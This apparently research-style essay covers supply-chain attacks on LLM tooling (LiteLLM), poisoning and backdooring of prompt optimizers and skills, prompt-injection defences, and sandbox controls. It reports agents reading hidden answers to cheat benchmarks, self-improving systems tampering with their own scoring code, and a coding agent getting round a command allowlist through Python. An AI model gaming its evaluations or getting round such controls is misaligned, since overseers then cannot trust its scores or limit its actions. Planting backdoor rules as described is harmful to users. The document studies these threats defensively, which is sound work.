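Suppose the shop had installed a malicious release while tuning its support assistant with DSPy. The table compares that tuning run with an engineer's work on a hand-tuned version that also uses LiteLLM.

| | What the malware did or could do | In an optimization run | With a hand-tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Stole keys from files and environment variables | Keys for the answering, judging and drafting models | Key for the answering model, and any others the engineer uses |
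| Data | Stole database passwords that could open customer records | Past conversations and reference answers | The same conversations, if the engineer can reach them |
| Scores | No reported tampering | Replies from a judge model, which pass through LiteLLM | Often no automatic score to change |
| Write access | Stole code-repository credentials and waited for instructions | Prompts, worked examples, scoring code and test requests | Prompts and any tests the engineer keeps |

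The theft of keys would have been much the same in both cases. An optimization run may hold more keys, since it often uses a separate model for judging or drafting, but the engineer's laptop might hold more of the other secrets. A stolen database password would expose the shop's customers however the shop had written its prompts.

The two differ most in their scores. In versions of DSPy that call models through LiteLLM, both the assistant's answers and the judge's verdicts pass through that package. Malicious code there could raise the score of any reply granting a refund without a photo, and the optimizer would then keep prompts that led to such replies. Removing LiteLLM afterwards would stop the tampering but leave those prompts in place.

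Nobody has reported that the March malware altered a model's replies, but a bug in LiteLLM shows how hard such tampering might be to notice. In July 2026, two versions rearranged the instructions in some requests to Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. According to LiteLLM's incident reports (2026), the requests still succeeded and the answers were correct, but some customers' daily costs doubled or tripled. The only signs were the bill and a measure of how often the system reused earlier work. An attacker who changed a judge's scores might not cause either sign.

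The tampering would also have to last long enough to affect an optimization run. The malicious packages were available for 40 minutes, enough time for several simple DSPy runs of about ten minutes each, and an infected machine could stay infected for much longer. But even full control of the scores doesn't guarantee a dangerous prompt, since the typical prompt in Zhao and colleagues' experiments was much less harmful than the worst one.

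Secrets can also reach an optimizer without any attack. On March 18, six days before the compromise, LiteLLM reported another bug that could copy customers' keys in plain text into logs and traces, which developers use to follow what an application did. An engineer debugging the assistant could see such a key. An optimizer that learned from those traces would also send the key to the drafting model, which might belong to another company. The optimizer could also copy the key into a prompt, as GEPA seems to have done with a training question.

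This overlap between model calls and tuning data may be growing. In later posts, LiteLLM (2026) announces tools that find repeated failures across thousands of agent traces, turn production traffic into evaluations, and let teams share skills. A company that used all these tools would depend on one supplier for its model calls and for much of what it uses to improve its assistant.

### Whether a hand-tuned pipeline would have been hit equally

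If the shop already used LiteLLM to run its assistant, adding an optimizer wouldn't have created a new way in, because the same package would have stolen the same keys from the hand-tuned version. Most victims were probably in this situation, since far more teams used LiteLLM than tuned their prompts automatically.

The answer changes if the shop called its model provider directly and installed DSPy only to tune the prompts. LiteLLM would then have entered the shop's systems because of the optimizer, so tuning would have added an entry point. That weakness comes from how DSPy's developers built the software. An optimizer that called the provider directly would not have had it, and DSPy 3.5.0 no longer has it.

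Installing packages more often also raises the chance of getting a compromised version. An optimizer that runs on a schedule may reinstall everything in a fresh environment each time. Suppose it does this once a day at a random time, with no limits on versions. Its chance of installing during a 46-minute window on the day of the attack is 46 divided by 1,440, or about 3%. For an engineer who reinstalls packages once a week, the chance is about 0.5%. If NHS Digital's longer window is correct, the chances are 12% and 2%.

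| How often the team installs packages | Chance with a 46-minute window | Chance with a 179-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 77% | 100% |
| Once a day | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Once a week | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The extra risk comes from frequent installation, so a hand-tuned assistant that the shop rebuilds after every small code change would have it too. In either case, a team that specified exact versions of all its packages would have avoided the malicious releases. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with its dependencies, was unaffected in March because it specified exact versions.

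A tuned assistant could also be less exposed than a hand-tuned one. The shop might run DSPy once on a separate machine and copy the finished prompt into its live system, without ever installing DSPy there. An attacker would then find nothing new to exploit in the live system except the contents of the prompt.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials, paused new releases, and began separating the build steps and signing what they published. Attackers succeeded again on October 21, 2026, when LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. It contained compiled malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running the attackers' commands.

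In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's official release process, and in October they compromised it. The malicious October version therefore carried LiteLLM's real signature and reached the container registries as well as PyPI. LiteLLM states that the attackers had to defeat several independent security controls. Customers using the private enterprise release were not affected.

DSPy 3.2.1 set no upper limit on the LiteLLM version, so it would have accepted the malicious release, 1.107.0. Anyone who newly installed DSPy 3.2.1 while that release was available could have received it, unless they had set their own limit. DSPy 3.5.0 doesn't install LiteLLM, so it would not have installed the malicious release.

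The October case also shows why first reports of an attack deserve caution. LiteLLM published an account the same day, then warned two days later that some of it was inaccurate or incomplete and issued a corrected version. Its detailed notice on the March attack is from the first week of that investigation, when the maintainers still described the cause as their current understanding.

### Other packages, extensions and skills

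Attackers have compromised AI packages besides LiteLLM. In May 2026 they published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including Mistral AI's official package for calling its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package. Applications that reached Mistral's models through LiteLLM were therefore safe from this attack, while those that used Mistral's own package might not have been, regardless of whether anyone had tuned them.

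Later cases in other parts of AI pipelines include poisoned memory packages from MemTensor in September 2026, an altered Claude Code extension in the Cursor code editor's marketplace in October, and poisoned releases of Microsoft Agent Framework in November. People use all three kinds of software without an optimizer, so a hand-tuned pipeline with the same component would generally face the same initial compromise.

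The effects of a compromise could differ by component. A memory package handles the notes that an agent learns from, so malicious code in it could change those notes before an optimizer reads them. A coding extension may have permission to edit prompts and tests along with the rest of a project. An agent framework often handles the tool calls and results that make up most of a trajectory. In each case, an optimizer could turn a temporary change into a lasting instruction. These possibilities are inferred from where the components sit in the pipeline and go beyond what the incidents establish.

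Skills give attackers a more direct route because people download the stored instructions themselves. The security vendor Zenity reported cloned skills, and another vendor, AIR, gave a demonstration in June 2026. Both have a commercial interest in the risk, and a demonstration shows what an attacker could do, but not how often attacks happen.

Suppose the shop downloads a cloned refund skill containing one harmful instruction and tunes the file with SkillOpt. If the instruction doesn't affect the held-out score, deleting it won't raise the score, so the optimizer may leave it in. The tuned file would then perform better than the original but still contain the instruction, and staff might trust it more because it had passed the shop's own tests. An engineer improving the file by hand could also miss the instruction, but would at least have to read the file.

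People can share finished pipelines in the same way, since DSPy can save a tuned program to a file for someone else to load. The 3.3.0 beta leaves model keys out of the saved settings and requires the user's explicit permission before importing custom code that the file refers to. Without that permission step, loading a stranger's pipeline could run the stranger's code.

### What incident reports can show about optimizers

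The LiteLLM reports document stolen credentials and malware that persisted on infected machines. They are strong evidence that attackers can reach the software that optimizers run on. They provide no direct evidence that optimizers spread the damage, because none of them describes an optimizer writing the corruption into a prompt, a worked example or a skill.

However, the lack of reports is weak evidence that prompts weren't altered. LiteLLM told affected users to look for the malicious versions, a particular file and connections to two addresses, and to replace their passwords and keys. These are sensible steps against credential theft, but a user could complete them all without checking whether any prompts had changed.

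Incident reports also rarely record how the victims built their applications. If optimizers were as common among victims of the LiteLLM compromise as in the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, about one victim in eleven would have used one even if optimizers added no risk. The download counts include none of the figures investigators would need to detect an extra risk: how many tuned and hand-tuned pipelines used the package, how often each kind installed it, and how many of each kind the attackers compromised.

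A company that was tuning a pipeline on March 24 or October 21 could investigate its own run if it had kept the prompts from before and after, the scores the optimizer received, and the judge model's original replies. If it had kept only the final prompt, the safest course would be to discard it and repeat the run on a clean machine with new keys.

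## Provenance: what records of origin can and cannot prevent

Provenance is a checkable record of where an item came from and what changed it. A company that has kept only its final prompt can't trace a sentence in it back to the ticket it came from. Software publishers already keep provenance records for packages, and better use of them would have stopped some of the compromises of 2026. Records for prompts, memories and skills are newer, and researchers have tested few of them against attacks.

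### Pinned versions and hashes

A developer pins a package by naming the exact version to install. But a version is sometimes only a label, and whoever controls the label can attach it to different code. Attackers did this with the scanner Trivy before the LiteLLM compromise.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends storing the hash next to the version number, so that the installer refuses a file that doesn't match. This protects a team only against changes made after the hash is recorded. If the file was already malicious, its hash will still match. Fixing the version and hash also blocks security updates until someone changes both and decides again whether to trust the new file.

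### Signed build records and publishing without passwords

A signed build record identifies the build service that made a package, the source code it used and the release instructions it followed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for these records. Sigstore is a signing service that lets developers sign without keeping a permanent key. The build service confirms the identity of the running job, and Sigstore issues a certificate for it. An installer that required such a record would have rejected the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, because the attackers uploaded them outside the normal release process.

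Trusted publishing removes the stored password that those attackers stole. A developer tells the package registry which code repository and release workflow (a file of automated steps) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, the registry exchanges a signed identity token for a credential that expires within minutes, as Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. On npm, the main JavaScript package registry, publishing this way also adds a signed build record automatically, according to npm's owner, GitHub (2025).

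*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* is too optimistic about trusted publishing, as two attacks showed soon after it came out. It says that trusted publishing eliminates the LiteLLM attack route entirely, and that a compromised developer account can't publish a malicious package through it.

In May, attackers proposed a code change to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and the project's automated checks ran the attackers' code with too much access. The code corrupted a cache that the release workflow later used, then took the workflow's identity token from memory. The attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid records of origin that named the right repository and workflow. SLSA (2026) explains that the records accurately described a build that the attackers had corrupted. npm's records meet SLSA's Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated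 record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and from signing secrets, which would have blocked this attack.

In June, attackers used a Red Hat maintainer's account to put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches of the code, then published more than 30 packages containing a credential-stealing worm. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, points out that the signed records named the temporary branches, but nobody checked. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that a compromised npm package in a September campaign also had a valid record.

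### Signed models, signed skills and inventories

A publisher can sign a model's weights or a skill file as well. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, has the agent's software verify the distributor's signature whenever it installs a skill. This check would help the shop notice a skill that someone had altered or cloned under another name. A signature wouldn't help against a backdoored retriever like the one Xu and colleagues built, because the attacker who trained it would also be its genuine publisher. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) argues that a signed skill is still untrusted code until someone has verified that it behaves as described.

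An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component of an application, including the ones that other components bring in. It blocks nothing by itself, but on March 24 a team could have used one to check within minutes whether its copy of DSPy had installed a malicious LiteLLM release. An inventory of an AI pipeline would also need to list models, datasets, prompts and skills. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) proposes that each skill include a declaration of its subject, the models it works with and the tools it can call, and that the agent's software enforce this declaration when loading the skill.

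The table assumes that users had pinned an earlier, clean version and that their installers required a signed record.

| Compromise in 2026 | Pinned version and hash | Signed build record or signature | Publishing without a stored password |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Blocked: the new file would not match | Blocked: the uploads had no record from the real release process | Partly blocked: no password to steal, but a scanner in the release job might have obtained a temporary credential |
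| TanStack, May | Blocked | Missed: the record was valid | Missed: attackers took the temporary token |
| Red Hat, June | Blocked | Could have revealed it: the record named an unusual branch | Missed: npm accepted the counterfeit workflow |
| LiteLLM, October | Blocked | Missed: the real release system signed the file | Missed: the real release system published it |
| Cloned skills | Missed if the user's first copy was malicious | Could have revealed it: the signer would be unfamiliar | Doesn't apply to a clone published under the attacker's own account |

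Pinning works best here partly because it blocks every new release, good or bad. It would not have protected someone who first installed LiteLLM on the morning the malicious release was available.

### How npm trusted the wrong repository

Trusted publishing can also fail when no attacker has touched the developer's account or code. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number, but npm recorded only the repository's name. If a developer renamed or deleted a repository, an attacker could register the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and receive permission to publish the developer's package.

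The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined downloads a month, and demonstrated the attack on a package of its own. The malicious release had a valid build record naming the attacker's repository. That repository had the name npm expected, so an installer that compared only names would have accepted the release.

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful release from a repository. The flaw therefore exposed only packages whose developers had set up trusted publishing but never used it from that repository. GitHub also limits the risk by retiring the names of some popular repositories when their owners' accounts disappear.

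Bloom reported the problem on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. An unused publishing permission now expires after 48 hours, and the first release ties it to the permanent number. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw. In September GitHub had separately begun to require a malware scan before a maintainer can approve a staged package, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Unlike a record of origin, a scan examines the package's contents.

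### What an optimizer would have to record

When an engineer edits the shop's prompts by hand, version-control software can show who changed which line and when, but rarely which conversations the engineer had been reading. An optimizer could automatically record which conversations it used, so an assistant it tunes might be easier to repair than one tuned by hand.

| Item | What the shop would record |
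|---|---|
| Each past request | The customer's account, the date, and whether the optimizer used the request for training or for held-out testing |
| Each score or reference answer | The customer, employee or judge model that supplied it |
| Each changed instruction | The previous wording, the trajectories and critiques behind the change, and the test scores |
| Each finished prompt | Its hash and the list of changes it contains |

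The source of the held-out answers matters as much as the source of the training examples. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the skill optimizer SkillOpt questions that contained a trigger and had false reference answers. In one set of runs, 10 of 100 training answers were false. The optimizer drafted the planted rule but never adopted it when the held-out answers were clean. When 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 held-out answers were also false, it adopted the rule each time. Each condition had only one run, so these results don't establish a threshold.

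SkillOpt already saves much of the information needed to trace a planted rule. Koh and colleagues used these files to follow one from the first proposal, through merging and ranking, to the finished skill. In their main experiment, 30% of 400 training answers were false and the held-out answers were clean. All three finished skills gave the planted answer to all 200 test questions with the trigger and to none without it. When the researchers deleted the rule from one of these skills, it no longer gave the planted answer to any of the 200 questions with the trigger, and it still answered 174 of 200 ordinary questions correctly. A company investigating an attack might not know which rule to delete, as the researchers did.

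The saved files also showed why some attacks failed. On spreadsheet tasks, none of the finished skills contained the exact rule. The model that proposes edits has instructions not to copy specific values from a task, and it usually dropped the details the attack needed.

SkillOpt accepts or rejects a group of edits together, so it can accept a harmful edit along with a useful one. In a test on 40 questions, the planted rule alone left the average score at 0.17. A useful edit raised it to 0.37 on its own and 0.38 with the rule. A history of each edit would let the shop remove the rule and keep the improvement. Koh and colleagues suggest keeping such histories but haven't tested them as a defence.

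### Systems that track what a memory came from

Most existing records weren't designed for this kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 153 of 435 works deal with provenance, mostly through fixed logs that don't show what the agent derived from each entry. The link between an entry and what came from it is most likely to be lost when a model condenses several memories into one, which is when an investigator would need it most.

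Some newer systems record more. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores each memory's creator, source, trust score and full change history, so that an operator can isolate everything one agent wrote. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) keeps numbered versions of an agent's skills and records how each skill changed. The agent scored higher with these skills than without them in every run, but the experiment did not test whether the records help after an attack.

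*MemLineage* has the most direct security test. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, sign every memory and also record which earlier entries influenced it. Each entry has a risk label *L*, from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside content. A new entry *c* inherits the highest label among the earlier entries *p* that influenced it strongly enough:

$$L(c)=\max_p\ \mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\,L(p)$$

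The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, estimates how much *p* influenced *c*. The bracketed term is 1 if *w* exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks whether the action depends on an entry with a risky label.

Ouyang and Hou tested three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped only the attack that came from an unregistered writer. They missed an attack in which the agent stored its own summary of an outside document, because the agent's signature on it was genuine. The full system stopped all three. In trials with GPT-5.3-codex, the agent took the planted action in 5 of 20 attempts without a defence and in none of 20 with it. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7. These times exclude the extra model call needed if a second model estimates the weights.

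The protection depends on those estimates. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower than the one before, the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth entry in the chain loses its warning label, and the software treats it as trusted. An optimizer that rewrites a prompt for 50 rounds could easily produce a longer chain.

Setting every weight to 1 would preserve the label, but the shop's tuned prompts all descend from customers' tickets, so every prompt would have the riskiest label and a strict rule would block every refund. Ouyang and Hou tried 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and outside material. A rule that labelled the whole context allowed none of them, while checking the origin of each value separately, such as a payment's recipient and amount, allowed 9. A prompt's general advice is harder to divide into such values, so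 for optimizers I expect lineage to be more useful for investigation and repair than for blocking actions automatically.

### Removing a bad source and rebuilding

Deleting the original record often doesn't stop an attack. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted the poisoned trajectories from which an agent had derived its skills, and 80% of the attacks that had worked through those skills still worked. They counted an attack as working if the agent selected a skill that their detectors flagged as harmful, so the figure doesn't measure actual damage.

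Results from the same study support keeping a record of the trajectories each skill was derived from. A model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned trajectories but only 11.4% of the skills derived from them. An investigator who suspected a skill would therefore learn more from its source trajectories than from the skill itself.

Suppose the shop discovers that the false ticket about the goodwill programme entered the tuning process in round 12 of 50. It could restore the prompts from round 11 and repeat the remaining 39 rounds without the ticket. If the ticket was also among the held-out requests, it could have affected every earlier decision, and the shop should start again. Either way, rebuilding is likely to be easier than finding the bad ticket. Even a full restart needn't take long, since one of Koh and colleagues' clean SkillOpt runs took about 2.4 hours.

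A complete rollback requires a complete list of what the ticket influenced. The list in Chen and colleagues' survey of self-evolving agents includes summaries, search indexes, permissions, cached plans and material already shared with other systems. The optimizer's log won't include a refund the shop has already paid or a skill a partner has copied.

Deleting poisoned memory can also make a later investigation harder, because it removes evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists as an open question whether a system can remove such memory without breaking the audit trail. MemLineage partly addresses this by keeping the deleted entry's fingerprint in its log and adding a note that explains the deletion.

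### When the record is accurate and the lesson is harmful

A record of origin can prove who produced something, but not that it is harmless. Luo and colleagues' Trajectory Backdoor Attack needs only ordinary requests, so the poisoned trajectories would come from the shop's own assistant and carry genuine signatures. A check that accepted only that assistant's trajectories would accept all the poisoned ones.

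If the shop recorded which account started each trajectory, it could remove everything that came from the attacker's account once it discovered the attack. Before then, the account would look like any other customer's. If the attacker had hijacked the account, the record would identify its innocent owner.

The shop could also require that conversations with several customers support a lesson before the optimizer adopts it. Chen and colleagues, who developed PoisonedEvolution, explored a check on source diversity in a pilot. Requiring several sources would make an attack from one account harder, but they also consider attackers who use several fake accounts. A lesson can be harmful even when every account is real, as with the rule about checking the weather before every booking. The record of that rule's origin would be just as accurate if an engineer had written the rule after reading the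 same conversations.

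## Isolation: limiting what untrusted data can change and reach

A harmful lesson can still have an accurate record of origin, so a pipeline also needs isolation, which limits what untrusted data can influence and what a compromised part can reach. In the shop, a planted ticket shouldn't be able to choose the assistant's actions while it serves a customer, or change its instructions, scores or permissions while the optimizer tunes it. Researchers have tested isolation far more during customer service than during tuning.

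### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and extends it. A privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails or documents when the plan requires it and returns specific items, such as an address. An interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, a policy (a small function that the developer writes) checks those tags.

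An instruction hidden in an email therefore never reaches the planning model. It can still change a value, such as by replacing a supplier's account number with the attacker's. A policy that blocks payments to any account number taken from an email can prevent this.

CaMeL assumes that the user is trustworthy, but the shop's users are its customers, and one of them is the attacker, so the plan would have to come from the shop's own refund procedure. Suppose the procedure is to fetch the order, search for passages about damaged goods, ask the quarantined model whether they allow a refund without a photo and, if they do, refund the original card. The planted ticket couldn't redirect the money or add a step. It could still change the model's answer from no to yes, because it contains a false claim rather than a command. To prevent that, the shop would need another policy that lets only help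 pages, not old tickets, determine the refund rules.

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts, which can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as never paying a refund before checking for a photo. Their method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports weaknesses in CaMeL's defences, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's use of Python makes strong guarantees about information flow hard to obtain.

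### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, labels every piece of data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. If trusted data has the label 0 and untrusted data has the label 1, a result made from several inputs gets the label

$$\ell(\text{result})=\max_i\,\ell(\text{input}_i)$$

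Software outside the model then blocks any sensitive call, such as a payment, whose label is 1. MemLineage applies a similar rule to memories, but ignores influence below a threshold.

If applied simply, the rule would make an agent useless as soon as it read one email, because everything afterwards would have the label 1. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the next step depends on the contents, a quarantined model can answer a question about them in a fixed format. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to contain an injected instruction, so a developer may decide to let the answer influence a sensitive action, although it can still be wrong.

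Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When the researchers kept the variables that hide text but turned off the policy checks, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text didn't stop every attack by itself.

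The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policies. But averaged over the four environments, an agent with no policies completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. A stronger model reduced this loss. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Some banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

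Later tests also found strong protection, but with major drawbacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on three of AgentDojo's environments. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared FIDES's policy with a newer one based on data provenance, using AgentDojo's built-in defence throughout.

| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 152 attacks | 84% |
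| | FIDES | 0 attacks | 50% |
| *AutoDojo*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 50.4% | 63.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.3% | 28.1% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Built-in defence alone | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| | With FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| | With the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Much of the drop in completed tasks seems to come from labels that spread too far. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under FIDES's policy, and only slightly more attacks got through. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than most alternatives, and no attack got past a policy on untrusted data.

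The protection also depends on the policies that developers write. CaMeL was much less effective when Li and colleagues adapted it to their own benchmark.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats unlabeled tools as trusted. Once one untrusted item enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that item. The checks run inside the agent's software, and attackers poisoned releases of the framework in November.

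### Simpler restrictions on coding agents

Most coding agents rely on cruder controls, such as blocking network access. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine security settings in up to six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot, all running GLM-5.2. The agents worked on 23 programming tasks with malicious material planted in files, tool descriptions and outside services. Here the ASR is the share of checks that found an effect the attacker wanted, and useful work is the share of legitimate-task checks that the agent passed.

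| Setting (the paper's abbreviation) | ASR, off to on (%) | Useful work, off to on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation (NI) | 57.1 to 0.8 | 90.9 to 66.4 |
| Read-only mode (RO) | 8.3 to 0.8 | 69.8 to 35.8 |
| Command allowlisting (CAL) | 98.1 to 50.0 | 99.2 to 97.7 |
| Command denylisting (CDL) | 41.7 to 1.3 | 94.6 to 99.8 |
| Path restriction (PR), which limits access to files | 95.0 to 46.9 | 81.6 to 81.9 |
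| Permissions for outside tools (MCP) | 82.2 to 54.2 | 73.3 to 73.9 |
| Project trust (PT), which limits what a project's own files can configure | 75.3 to 40.3 | 100 to 80.0 |
| Prompt-injection filtering (PIF) | 26.7 to 23.3 | 85.0 to 83.1 |
| Auto-approve (AA), which skips confirmations | 29.2 to 95.6 | 77.1 to 95.4 |

Network isolation lowered the ASR by 56.3 points but also reduced useful work by 24.5 points. Nearly all of that loss came from steps that needed the network. In one task, isolation stopped a malicious package from sending data to the attacker, but it also stopped the agent from downloading the packages it had to install. Command lists, path restriction and tool permissions cut the ASR by 28 to 48 points with little or no loss of useful work. Project trust would belong in this group, except that Gemini CLI would not start in an untrusted project. The other four harnesses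 tested with and without this setting did all their useful work either way.

Zhu and colleagues tested each setting on a different set of two to four tasks, so readers can't use the table to rank the settings. The averages also hide large differences between harnesses. Path restriction stopped every attack in Codex CLI and gptme but almost none in Claude Code and Qwen Code. The filtering result comes from gptme alone. An agent may also bypass a setting. When Qwen Code's allowlist rejected a malicious program, the agent ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list.

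### What run-time isolation takes for granted

All of these defences treat some text as trustworthy. Costa and colleagues assume that nobody has corrupted the system messages and tool descriptions, and CaMeL treats the system prompt as trusted. This is reasonable when an employee wrote that text, but an optimizer writes prompts after reading strangers' tickets. Once the goodwill programme is in the rewriter's prompt, FIDES would treat it as the shop's own instruction. Chen and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then a workflow policy and finally authority over tools.

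Under a strict policy, labelling the tuned prompt as untrusted would block every refund, as with MemLineage, so the shop needs a boundary around the optimizer instead. Four controls could help: keeping production keys out of the optimizer's reach, protecting the score, learning separately from different customers, and keeping permissions fixed. There is some evidence about protecting scores and separating users' data. The case for restricting keys and fixing permissions rests mainly on reasoning and on tests of related systems.

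### An optimizer without production keys

Untrusted text is most dangerous when the model reading it has access to something valuable. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 4,174 automated GitHub workflows with agents that an outsider could hijack, for example to leak credentials.

The shop could run its optimizer in a sandbox containing copies of old tickets, a dummy refund tool that only records calls, and a model key with a low spending limit. A ticket that hijacked the drafting model could then neither pay a refund nor open the customer database, and a malicious package would find only the limited key. No published experiment appears to compare an optimizer that has production keys with one that doesn't, but the reasoning is simple and a sandbox takes little effort to set up. Isolation might even make automated tuning safer than manual tuning, because an engineer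 who tunes the assistant by hand often needs access to the live system for other work.

The finished prompt has to leave the sandbox to be useful, so the sandbox can't contain it. A stricter design would borrow FIDES's quarantined model, which would read each failed conversation and choose one of eight possible causes, such as "the query left out the damage". The drafting model would see only the chosen causes. Each ticket could then contribute at most three bits, so the name of the goodwill programme wouldn't get through. But the optimizer would miss any problem that wasn't on the list, and much of the benefit of optimizers such as GEPA comes from reading what went wrong in detail. This design is a proposal by analogy with FIDES and hasn't been tested.

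### A score that requests can't write to

The best evidence at the second boundary concerns where software computes the score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) used 419 recorded episodes from 178 tasks to study agents that had cheated on benchmarks, and identified which episodes each kind of isolation would have made impossible. Moving the scorer to a separate environment would have fully protected 82% to 95% of the tasks exposed to each of four weaknesses: seeing hidden answers, changing trusted files, passing extra material to the scorer, and forging the source of a score. Making task files read-only would have protected only about a third of the tasks where agents could change trusted files, and would have done less against forged scores.

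Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with these protections, so agents might have found other ways to cheat. In those tasks the agents themselves cheated, whereas the shop's attacker is a customer, but a separate scorer would limit both.

Wahi saw the same weakness in optimization runs without a sandbox. Agents found stored results from earlier evaluations, read the expected answers and copied them. Wahi discovered this only because the agents passed a test case that was impossible to pass without cheating.

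The shop can protect the score by sending it to the optimizer's program as a separate number, never in the same text as the ticket. Marking where each request begins and ends is a weaker version of this. An attacker could still influence the number through the ticket if a judge model read it before grading the reply. Comparing the assistant's decisions with answers that employees wrote would prevent this. Customers' own ratings need different treatment, since an attacker is allowed to submit them.

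Isolation can't correct a bad scoring rule. In the analysis by Zheng and colleagues, no form of isolation helped when the scorer accepted a failed check by default or measured the wrong thing. Wahi's earlier prototype recorded a 3 whenever the model produced no rating, and it would have made the same error on an isolated machine.

Optimizers that can edit their own scoring code are a harder case. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to check the published runs of four self-improving systems and one automated researcher. The model flagged between 18% and 85% of iterations for changes that distorted results or broke rules, although no outside attacker was involved. In HyperAgents, 59% of the flagged changes affected evaluation. Some changes from the first ten iterations lasted until the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.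 The final best agents contained an average of 5.2 flagged changes in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The checking model caught 75% of the tampering the researchers planted and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless edits. An iteration may contain many edits, so some flagged iterations are probably false alarms. The study also has no comparison group with a protected scorer, so it is better evidence that isolation is needed than that it helps.

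### Learning separately from different customers

If the assistant learned from each customer separately, a planted ticket could affect only the attacker's own service. Commercial assistants already separate memories this way. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account, while the memory service Mem0 keeps all users' entries in one database and filters them by user.

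Such filters can have gaps. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live memory service and found that requesting an entry by its identifier could bypass some of the limits within a customer's account, a flaw the developers have fixed. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) argues that giving every user a separate context and memory prevents one user from influencing another. Both papers address access to stored data, and neither measures whether separation stops poisoned lessons from spreading through an optimizer.

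Full separation also wouldn't suit the shop, because most customers write once or twice a year, far too little for tuning a prompt. Separation is more practical for a company that runs assistants for several shops. Suppose it serves ten shops with 100 tickets each, and an attacker plants ten tickets at one of them. If the company pools the tickets, 1% are poisoned, and an optimizer that makes 150 draws has a 78% chance of reading at least one. The resulting prompt then goes to all ten shops. If the company tunes each shop's assistant separately, the optimizer for the attacked shop will almost certainly read a poisoned ticket, because such tickets make up 10% of that shop's data, but the other nine shops are safe.

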